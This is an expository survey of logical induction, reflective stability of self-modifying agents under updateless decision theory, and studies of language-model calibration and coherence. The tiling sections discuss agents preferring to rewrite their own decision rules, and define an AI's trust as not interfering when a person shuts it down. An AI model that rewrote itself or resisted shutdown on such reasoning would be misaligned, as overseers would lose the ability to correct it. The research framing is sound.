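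In this set-up, the reasoner posts a price each day for every mathematical sentence. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence φ is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a credence of 10%. A theorem-prover also publishes a growing list of results. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many tickets to buy or sell, given the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs to choose its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value its tickets in every plausible world, meaning every way of making sentences true or false that fits the published list and the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed level in any plausible world, but can rise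 without limit.

**A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.**

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Once the theorem-prover publishes the result, every ticket is worth $1, and the trader gains another 50 cents each day. These prices therefore fail the test.

A trader can also profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of φ and ψ is true, but can't prove either separately. Ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list, these twenty tickets are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the criterion as a weaker form of the traditional betting argument for coherence.

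### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that meets the criterion. It works through a list of all the efficient traders and combines them into a single fund. Each trader has a budget that limits its losses, and traders further down the list have smaller shares of the fund. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the fund can make almost no profit, whichever sentences are true.

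The fund's trades depend on the prices, which seems to make this circular. A rule for adjusting trial prices solves the problem. It adds to each price the number of tickets the fund would buy at that price, or subtracts the number it would sell, but stops at $0 or $1. Suppose the fund would buy 10 × (0.5 − p) tickets on some sentence at price p. At 45 cents it would buy half a ticket, so the rule moves the price to 95 cents. At 55 cents it would sell half a ticket, so the rule moves the price to 5 cents. At 50 cents it would not trade, so the price stays the same.

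If the fund's trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged, however many sentences the fund trades in. At those prices, the fund buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm tries sets of fractional prices until it finds one close enough to those prices that the fund can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The fund's total gain therefore never reaches $1.

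If any efficient trader could gain without limit, so could its share of the fund. The other traders' losses, scaled by their shares, total at most $2, so they could not cancel this gain. The fund would therefore also gain without limit, which the prices prevent.

The argument fails if traders can react abruptly to prices. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would profit at any price, just as Oakes's adversary defeats every forecast with a sudden jump. A continuous trader must reduce its orders gradually as the price approaches 50 cents, as if it could read prices only to a limited precision. At some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, it therefore does neither.

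### What the prices learn

The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a ticket at the low price and sell it at the high one. The trader would make at least 20 cents each time and never hold more than one ticket. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent.

More usefully, prices can become accurate long before proofs appear. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let G(n) be a sentence that is true if and only if it has no proof of f(n) characters or fewer. If arithmetic is consistent, every G(n) has a proof, but only one longer than f(n) characters. A program can write down G(n) quickly, so a trader could buy a ticket on G(n) whenever its price on day n was well below $1, and wait for the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of G(n) on day n must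 therefore tend to $1, even though the proof may appear much later. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of the earlier ones.

A logical inductor learns that each digit of π has exactly one of ten possible values, so its prices for those values add up to about $1 for digits far enough along. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in those digits, each price approaches 10 cents.

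### Calibration in fact

Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be sentences that an efficient program can list, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several calibration results about the price of φₙ on day n.

The Recurring Calibration theorem applies when infinitely many sentences have prices between two figures, such as 79 and 81 cents. If the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, its limit lies within that range. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to the range, or comes arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often.

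Recurring Unbiasedness extends this to other selections. A critic gives each sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, using an efficient rule that may depend continuously on the prices, and the weights must add up to infinity. Let Tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The average bias after n days is

(w₁(P₁(φ₁) − T₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − Tₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

This average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero.

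The fraction of sentences that are true need not converge. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each cluster is tied to a different far-off digit of π. If the digit is even, every sentence in the cluster is true, and if it is odd, every sentence is false. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should assign each sentence a probability of 50%. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the cluster of 10,000 is then false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are true.

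Feedback solves the problem, as it does in Dawid's theorem. The average bias tends to zero if the critic leaves long enough gaps between the sentences he selects for an efficient program to work out whether each one is true before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next. In the example, he could select one sentence from a cluster, wait until a program had time to calculate the digit, and then select one from a much later cluster.

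These theorems concern how often the sentences are actually true, whereas Dawid's theorem concerns how often a forecaster expects to be right. A logical inductor is calibrated because a trader would otherwise make money from its errors, and the trader's winnings depend on what the axioms prove. The guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it does not require the inductor to start with sensible opinions about π.

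Unlike Foster and Vohra's randomised forecaster, a logical inductor must also eventually learn any pattern in the sentences that an efficient trader could use.

### Beliefs about its own prices

A logical inductor's prices come from a program, so claims about them are mathematical claims, and it has to price those as well. The Introspection theorem shows that it learns to do this accurately. Let aₙ and bₙ be lower and upper limits that an efficient program can calculate, possibly from the prices themselves, and let δₙ be any efficiently computable positive margins that shrink to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

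- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

This resembles the reflection principle of Christiano and his colleagues. No algorithm can satisfy that principle, but a logical inductor comes close enough to avoid the same paradoxes.

For example, let χₙ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders would buy if the price stayed well below 80 cents, because the sentences would be true, and sell if it stayed well above, because they would be false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents. It comes so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it is on, and any such trader would see an 80% chance that it is below. Recurring Unbiasedness then implies that the proportion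 of these sentences that are true returns close to 80% infinitely often.

A critic who could select exactly the χₙ priced below 80 cents would still find the prices badly calibrated, because all of those sentences are true and every other χₙ is false. The calibration theorems apply only to critics whose selections change gradually with the price.

### What it expects to believe later

To describe what a logical inductor expects of its later prices, we need a notion of expectation. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, let Eₙ[X] be the average of its prices on day n for the n claims "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". Let f(n) be some day after day n, given by a rule that is easy enough to calculate. The theorem called No Expected Net Update is that the difference between

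Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

tends to zero as n grows. If the inductor expects its later price for a claim to be 60 cents, it learns to set the price at about 60 cents now. A coherent forecaster expects the same of her later credences, but hers change because she makes observations, while the inductor's can change merely because it has had more time to compute.

Expecting the later price to equal today's price on average falls short of trust. Suppose today's price is 50 cents, and the inductor thinks the later price is equally likely to be 10 or 90 cents. The average is 50 cents, but the inductor might still not regard a later price of 90 cents as a sign that the claim is true.

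The Self-Trust theorem fills this gap. Roughly, the inductor's present credence in a claim is at least p, conditional on its later credence in that claim being above p. Dorst's Trust principle has the same form, with the right credence in place of the later one.

The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a gradual condition. Let pₙ be a threshold that an efficient program can calculate, continuously, from the prices up to day n, and let δₙ be any efficiently computable positive width. Let Iₙ be 0 if the later price P_f(n)(φₙ) is at or below pₙ, and 1 if it is at or above pₙ + δₙ. Between those two points, Iₙ rises in a straight line. If we also count φₙ as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, the theorem is:

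**Eₙ[φₙ × Iₙ] ≥ pₙ × Eₙ[Iₙ], except for a possible shortfall that tends to zero as n grows.**

Dividing both sides by Eₙ[Iₙ] gives the rough version. The division is safe only if the inductor's probability for the condition doesn't approach zero, because a tiny shortfall divided by an even tinier probability can be large. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about what the inductor would believe if it learned that it will later have a credence it is now almost sure it will never have.

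### Why the condition must be gradual

Let ψₙ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents. The price that day will be very close to 50 cents, and today the inductor considers it about equally likely to fall on either side. But if the later price is 50 cents or more, ψₙ is false.

A sharp version of Self-Trust would require the inductor to assign a credence of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the claim that ψₙ is true and its later price is at least 50 cents. That claim is contradictory, so the inductor's credence in it tends to zero. The inductor is right not to defer to its later self, since it knows that the later price will be below 50 cents if ψₙ is true and at least 50 cents if ψₙ is false.

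The gradual version avoids this. With a threshold of 50 cents, Iₙ is almost zero when the later price is only just above the threshold, so both sides of the inequality are close to zero. With a threshold of 49 cents and a narrow width, Iₙ is 1 whichever side of 50 cents the price falls on, so the left side is about 0.5 and the right side about 0.49. The inductor can therefore give ψₙ a credence of about 50% on learning that its later credence will be very close to 50%, but near zero on learning that its later credence will be exactly 50%.

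### How a trader would profit from distrust

Suppose self-trust failed for a threshold of 80 cents. Ticket A pays $1 if φ is true and φ's price on a certain later day is above 80 cents. Ticket B pays $1 if φ's price that day is above 80 cents, whether or not φ is true. If B costs 50 cents today, self-trust requires A to cost at least 0.8 × 50 = 40 cents. Suppose A costs only 30 cents. A trader can then proceed as follows.

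1. Today it buys one A for 30 cents and sells 0.8 of a B for 40 cents, which leaves it 10 cents ahead.
2. If the later price of φ is 80 cents or less, A and B are both worthless, and the trader keeps its 10 cents.
3. If the later price is above 80 cents, the trader owes 80 cents on B. Its A now pays $1 exactly when φ is true, so it can sell an ordinary ticket on φ for more than 80 cents and use the money to pay the debt. If φ is true, A pays what the trader owes on the ticket it sold, and if φ is false, both are worthless.

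The trader makes at least 10 cents without knowing anything about φ. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat the trade, limiting its risk by waiting for the theorem-prover to confirm how earlier trades turned out. Its profits would grow without limit, so the prices would not come from a logical inductor.

In step 3, though, the trader sells a whole ticket if the price is slightly above 80 cents and nothing if it is exactly 80, and the rules don't allow such jumps. If A and B instead pay in proportion to Iₙ, the trader can sell Iₙ of a ticket on φ, a quantity that rises gradually with the price.

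### Certainty it never reaches

A logical inductor can also learn to rely on the axioms it starts from, as far as Gödel's theorem allows. For any computable function f, its credence on day n that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols tends to 1 as n grows. It can learn the same about a stronger theory, such as the standard axioms of set theory, if that theory is consistent. But its credence that arithmetic has no such proof of any length stays below 1, even in the limit.

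The limiting price of any claim that the axioms can neither prove nor refute lies strictly between $0 and $1. If the price of such a claim fell towards $0, a trader could buy one ticket for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. The axioms can't refute the claim, so there is always a plausible world in which every ticket pays. If the price rose towards $1, a trader could sell tickets in the same way.

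An inductor may never become certain of what its own prices will converge to. Suppose its program includes an instruction to set every price to $1 for good if it ever finds a contradiction in arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, the instruction never takes effect, and the price of "0 = 1" tends to zero. But arithmetic cannot prove that the price tends to zero, because it could then prove its own consistency. The inductor's credence in this true claim therefore stays below 1 in the limit. It can still come to trust its beliefs on later days that it can specify.

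### How long is the long run?

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 were set to zero. The same is true of any finite number of days, so the criterion does not limit how bad the beliefs may be on a given day. On a day when they are bad, the inductor's trust in its later beliefs may be as misplaced as its other beliefs.

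No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose one could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then test any sentence for provability by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence were provable, we would eventually find the proof. If it were not, its limiting price would be below $1, so for some margin we would eventually see a price outside that margin after the calculated day. This test would decide which sentences arithmetic proves, which no algorithm can do.

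*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* similarly objects that when a program can approach probabilities only in the limit, as with a logical inductor's limiting prices, its user doesn't know how fast the errors shrink. Scientists sensibly rely on statistical methods that are exact only for infinite samples, but they know roughly how fast the errors of those methods shrink. Once a logical inductor has learned a pattern, it prices the nth sentence in the pattern correctly by about day n, often long before that sentence is proved, but its user doesn't know when it will have learned the pattern.

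Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their algorithm for practical use. It searches for prices by brute force and cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. They suggest that a market with simpler traders and approximate prices might work well in a narrow field, but in 2016 nobody had tested this.

### Later work

Recent papers treat logical induction as a useful model of limited reasoning rather than as a working method. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies it to agents that can read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Such an agent either finds a proof within its time limit or does not, whereas a logical inductor could assign a probability to the other agent's cooperation and revise it as the search continues.

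*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* suggests requiring less of a reasoner than knowing every theorem. For instance, we might require only that a reasoner be certain of B once it has learned A and that A implies B.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) obtains error bounds by giving the reasoner access to a reflective oracle, which an ordinary computer doesn't have. The paper considers rules that cover only part of a sequence of 0s and 1s, such as a rule that fixes every even-numbered digit and leaves the others free. It represents each rule as a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next digit is 1. The reasoner's forecasts converge for rules of this kind, and the paper bounds their expected total squared error in terms of a description of the limits.

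## When does an agent have no wish to change how it reasons?

A logical inductor can learn to rely on its later probabilities, but it only assigns probabilities and doesn't act on them. An agent that acts on its beliefs and can rewrite its own program must also decide whether to keep the rule it will use to make later choices. Such an agent is reflectively stable if, by its own standards, it has no wish to change how it reasons or decides. A property of the agent "tiles" if the agent would preserve it in every successor or later version it chose to create.

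Many agents are unstable, meaning that they would change how they reason if they could. In a case that Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. After seeing heads, the agent can only lose by paying, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the toss, however, it expects to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 from being disposed to pay and nothing from being disposed to refuse. If it could edit its program then, it would remove the rule that makes it refuse.

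Demski and colleagues define trusting an agent as having no preference for modifying it. They treat an agent as a series of stages, each of which makes one decision. A set of properties tiles if earlier stages trust later ones even when the available modifications include some that would remove those properties. A property rarely tiles alone. For example, if an agent keeps its goal only because it reasons in a certain way, it must also have no wish to change that way of reasoning.

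Trust in this sense can also hold between people and AI systems. A person trusts an AI system if she would not want to change it, and the system trusts her if it does not want to interfere when she tries to shut it down.

### Choosing as if in advance

The theorems concern updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face, so it pays Omega the $10. It judges acts by its prior. Let E be the expectation under that prior, and let u be utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent.

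In Dai's original version, the agent decides one act at a time. When it observes o, it takes the act a that maximises

E[u | I do a when I observe o].

Under this version, an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If its credence that its other press is red is above 2/3, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, even though pressing green both times would pay more.

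Dai's 2010 version avoids this by choosing a whole policy at once. A policy π assigns an act to every possible observation, and the agent picks the one that maximises

E[u | my policy is π].

### A theorem for whole policies

Demski and colleagues pair each act of self-modification with an imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, if a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the imitation would be pretending to rewire them. We can then turn any policy that includes self-modification into one that behaves identically without it. We replace each self-modification with its imitation and add to the policy the later acts that the modification would have forced.

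The theorem assumes policy fairness, which means that expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. In a fair world, an agent may lose utility for walking east, since it could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. Some such assumption is necessary, because in an unfair world every agent that stayed the same could lose utility for doing so.

Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modification, and in a fair world the two are equally good. So an agent that chooses whole policies never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

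Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because the agent makes only one big decision and no stage has to trust another. Real agents can't work out in advance what to do in every situation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore proposed the Vingean principle, that a theorem about trust should allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. A chess player can trust a stronger partner's moves without foreseeing them. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's outline of the research programme, makes the same criticism of results that use reflective oracles, since it is easy to trust someone when you can foresee everything they will do.

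### Choosing act by act

An agent that decides one act at a time comes closer to meeting the principle, but a theorem about it has to exclude traps like the red and green buttons. Demski and colleagues first exclude them by assuming policy coordination, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts must also look at least as good as the agent's own act in the same situation. Together with policy fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

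Their main theorem makes the agent reason about how it will decide. Suppose a program runs a greenhouse. It opens or closes the blinds in the morning and waters lightly or heavily in the evening, with these expected utilities:

| | Light watering | Heavy watering |
|---|---|---|
| Blinds open | 6 | 8 |
| Blinds closed | 5 | 7 |

In the morning, the program could also edit itself so as to fix the evening's watering. The theorem needs five assumptions.

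- Limited self-modification: each edit fixes exactly one act, in some other situation, and that act cannot itself be an edit.
- Fine-grained fairness: closing the blinds and editing the program to water lightly is worth the same as closing the blinds and then watering lightly without an edit.
- Action coordination: the program is certain that the watering level that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination. This fails for the two buttons, where red can look best by itself although green twice is the best combination.
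- Knowledge of its decision procedure: the program is certain that in the evening it will choose whichever level has the higher expected utility. It need not know which level that is.
- Faith in joint argmax ("argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the maximum): if the program supposes only that the watering will be whichever level belongs to the best combination, it expects to do at least as well as if it supposed that combination outright.

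The proof compares an edit with the best the program can do without one. The table shows this comparison for the worst edit, which closes the blinds and fixes the watering level at light.

| Expected utility of | Value | Compared with the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the blinds and fixing light watering by an edit | 5 | |
| Closing the blinds, given light watering | 5 | Equal, by fine-grained fairness |
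| The best setting of the blinds, given light watering | 6 | At least as high, because closing them is one of the settings |
| The best combination | 8 | At least as high, because light watering is one of the levels |
| The best setting of the blinds, given whichever watering belongs to the best combination | 8 or more | At least as high, by faith in joint argmax |
| The best setting of the blinds, given whichever watering looks best by itself | The same | Equal, by action coordination |
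| The best setting of the blinds, with nothing supposed about the watering | The same | Equal, by knowledge of the decision procedure |

The last line is what the program expects if it sets the blinds and leaves its code alone. No edit can give a higher expectation, because the same steps apply to every edit, including the one that opens the blinds and fixes heavy watering. The program reaches this conclusion without knowing how it will water.

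### Faith in one's own maximising

Demski and colleagues consider the faith assumption too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent does not have to predict its later action, but it must value that action as highly as if it could. They call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The theorem fails for a more modest agent. Suppose the greenhouse program thinks there is a one in four chance that its evening estimates will wrongly favour light watering. It then values opening the blinds and choosing later at 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5. An edit that commits it to heavy watering is worth 8, so the program prefers the edit. An overconfident program that expected 12 from its evening choice would not edit its code. The faith assumption rules out underestimating later choices but allows overestimating them.

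An agent has good reason to doubt its own maximising, because the option it rates highest is likely to be one it has overrated. Suppose it chooses among ten options that are all worth 0, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the option with the highest error, so on average it expects about 1.54 and gets 0. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

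A Bayesian with the right prior corrects for the curse in advance, but a wrong prior makes the correction wrong. If the true values of the options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, half of the variance in the estimates is noise, so the agent should halve every estimate. The highest raw estimate averages 2.18. After halving, it averages 1.09, which is also the average true value of the option the agent picks.

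| True values of the options | What the agent believes about them | Average top estimate, corrected | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | All 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| All 0 | Standard deviation 1 | 0.77 | 0 |
| All 0 | Any value equally likely | 1.54 | 0 |

Suppose two agents both believe that the options' values have a standard deviation of 1. The first agent is right, but the second is in a world where every option is worth 0. Before they see any estimates, both expect to gain 1.09 by choosing, so both would refuse to edit their programs to skip the choice and collect a sure 0.5 instead. By refusing, the first agent gains an extra 0.59 on average, while the second ends up 0.5 worse off every time.

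The two agents are equally stable, for the same reason that Dawid's forecaster must expect to be calibrated. A coherent agent expects its corrected estimates to be right on average, even for the option it will pick because its estimate is the highest. So an agent can satisfy the faith assumption just by being coherent, without having done anything to justify its confidence. If the agent in the worthless world is certain of its figure for the standard deviation, it will attribute every disappointment to bad luck and keep refusing.

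Demski and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the theorem. The agent needs expectations about its own expectations, which raises the self-reference problems that Christiano and colleagues studied, and their solution is not computable. The theorem also covers only edits that fix a single act, which is a severe restriction. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax it, but not completely if the agent has to learn from experience, because an agent never sees the full consequences of a permanent change.

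### Replacing perfect logic with learning

An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would know which act it would select by maximising. Logical induction is a more realistic model, and *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for agents based on it. However, logical induction is hard to combine with updateless choice, because an updateless agent defers to its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.

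Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it later computes whenever that helps it, as an updateless agent already does with ordinary evidence. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and refuse to pay if the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the payment depends on what the agent would do averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. To treat computation the same way, we need to say what counts as an observation when an agent has only thought for longer. Eisenstat proposes counting the inductor's whole list of new prices as the observation, so that each revision is a conditionalisation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some further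 conditions will yield a tiling theorem.

Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class of self-modifying acts, whose effects were certain. Instead, the agent may believe that any act has some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its own circuits by accident.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the faith assumption by letting the agent value its later choice at up to ε less than the best combination. The remaining steps of the proof are all equalities, so the gap doesn't grow, and no edit can look more than ε better than leaving the code alone. The modest greenhouse program has an ε of 0.5 and prefers the edit by exactly that amount.

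The gap can also shrink with experience. The paper considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and tests hypotheses that each recommend an act and promise a payoff. Under certain conditions, the agent's preference for editing itself, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero. This average could still tend to zero if the agent strongly wanted to rewrite itself only on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single rewrite might be permanent.

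The conditions matter too. Suppose act A is worth 0.9 if the agent later makes a good choice and 0.2 if it makes a bad one, while act B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if the agent expects to choose badly after A and well after B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. One way to exclude such cases is to assume that the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choice in the other.

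Alternatively, the agent can commit to trying every combination of acts infinitely often, but on a shrinking fraction of rounds. It can then learn what an edit is worth by performing the acts the edit would have produced, without making the edit. This approach assumes that each combination has a constant average payoff, so it does not cover acts that could do permanent damage. The paper also leaves open what happens when a successor has its own logical inductor instead of sharing its predecessor's.

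Demski has since moved closer to that problem. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, he now puts less effort into perfecting decision theory and asks when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other the progress of AI.

### Stable agents with false beliefs

A reflectively stable agent expects that no change on the list would serve its goals better. It makes this judgement with its own probabilities, so the judgement is only as good as they are. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski describes an agent whose unlucky prior makes it wrongly believe that some act would be catastrophic. It avoids the act and so never finds out that it was wrong. Such an agent could be stable, since it would expect any change that made it try the act to be disastrous. Demski also notes that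 updateless decision theory recommends nothing until someone supplies a prior.

We can learn more from instability. If an agent would rewrite itself before Omega's toss, its decision rule fails by the agent's own standards, and we can discover this without knowing whether its beliefs are true. But instability is not always a defect. The modest greenhouse program wants to edit itself because it doubts its evening estimates, and if those doubts are justified, the edit is an improvement.

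Whether an agent is stable also depends on which modifications are available to it. An agent that refuses to trade its choice for a sure 0.5 might still accept a change that let it compare its past estimates with their results. If a new kind of change becomes possible, the agent has to check again whether it is stable, and it may be unable to tell. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies classical limits on what computers can decide to agents that accept a change only after verifying it.

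Another difficulty arises when a change affects how the agent chooses later changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a revised method may accept modifications by looser standards, so developers must recheck any guarantee they established for the old one. The survey cites experiments in which measures of alignment, meaning how well a system keeps to its intended goals and limits, shifted over a short sequence of updates. Whether safeguards would survive a longer sequence is still unknown.

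## How well do language models predict their own success?

People now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for long jobs such as fixing a bug in a large program. A failed attempt can waste hours or do damage. If a model could predict its failures, it could decline a job or ask for help. Many of these jobs have a clear test of success, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with the results.

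### Kinds of confidence

Suppose a model says that a certain bridge opened in 1932. Researchers could measure its confidence in several ways.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Token probability | Record the probability the model gave to "1932" when it wrote the answer |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage |
| Agreement among answers | Ask again many times, or in different words, and count how often it says 1932 |

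Measures of a model's confidence can disagree. A model may split its token probability between "1932" and "in 1932", although both mean the same thing. It may also repeat a common mistake every time, so its answers all agree but are wrong.

The timing of the estimate also matters. In-advance confidence is the probability of success that the model estimates before it attempts a task. After-the-fact confidence is the probability it estimates once it has an answer, after the attempt has used up time and money.

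The best-known early study is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022). According to *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026), Kadavath's team asked a model whether the answer it had just given was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes". In sufficiently large models, this probability was related to accuracy. The team also tested whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly.

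Since then the tasks have become longer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, point out that predicting success on a coding job means predicting the result of many edits, commands and tests, whereas Kadavath's models only had to judge whether they knew a fact. Many newer models also reason at length before they reply, so they might solve a short problem before estimating whether they can solve it. To prevent this, researchers have to turn the reasoning off or use longer tasks.

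In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) used 7,731 facts to compare a confidence measure based on token probabilities with one that also accounts for agreement across wordings. For the first, they gave each model a list of possible answers, calculated the probability it assigned to the sentence containing each one, scaled these probabilities to sum to 100%, and took the highest as the model's confidence. For the second, they put each fact in five wordings and averaged the model's confidence in its chosen answer, counting zero whenever it preferred another answer. If a model gives Afghanistan 90% in four wordings and prefers Iran in the fifth, its average confidence is 72%.

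Results for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model show that the second measure was much better calibrated. Model size is counted in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Average calibration gap, one wording | Average calibration gap, five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 39.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 1 billion | 35.0 points | 9.2 points |
| 4 billion | 26.7 points | 5.3 points |
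| 12 billion | 19.3 points | 5.3 points |

Averaging over wordings also gave the best Brier score for every model in the study. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the exact gaps may not hold for the largest commercial models.

### Are their probabilities coherent?

Dawid's theorem applies to forecasters who are coherent and who update by conditionalisation. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested the coherence of 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Each question went to a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. They then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the whole set of answers.

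In one case, a model gave a 40.00% probability to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either one happening. The first two probabilities sum to only 78.33%. At those odds, a gambler who buys a ticket paying $1 on each of the first two claims and sells one on the third is certain to gain about 3.3 cents, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

No model was fully coherent. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. When the researchers put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks could make incoherence up to ten times worse. In one of the most harmful, a user admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of 70%.

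More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, but the differences were small, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who always gave each range its long-run frequency would score about 0.205, so these questions left little room for skill.

### Do their beliefs move predictably?

An agent that conditionalises cannot expect its credence to rise or to fall, a property known as the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models have this property when they learn from examples. They showed a model the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin and let it continue the sequence. The model generates the later tosses itself, so they contain no new information about the coin. Its forecast may change in any one continuation, but the average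 forecast over many continuations should remain the same as it was after the fiftieth toss.

Falck and colleagues compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two smaller models with a Bayesian who starts by treating every possible coin bias as equally likely. When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, they fell outside it more often. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test that used invented medical records in ordinary language. The researchers warn that a drug company could not safely use such a model to fill in the missing half of a clinical trial, because its predictions might depend on the order in which it generated the patients.

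*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale condition to a model's repeated answers to one question, without assuming that the order of the answers doesn't matter. If the condition holds, the model's belief must converge to a limit, and the spread of possible limits measures the model's uncertainty.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied models that reason in writing before they answer. A second model read each step and rated the first model's belief in a claim from 0 to 1. Let b be the belief at one step and Δb the change by the next. The researchers fitted the line

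Δb = M × b + a constant.

If the beliefs form a martingale, M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will, on average, move 6 points further upward in one step than one that starts at 20%.

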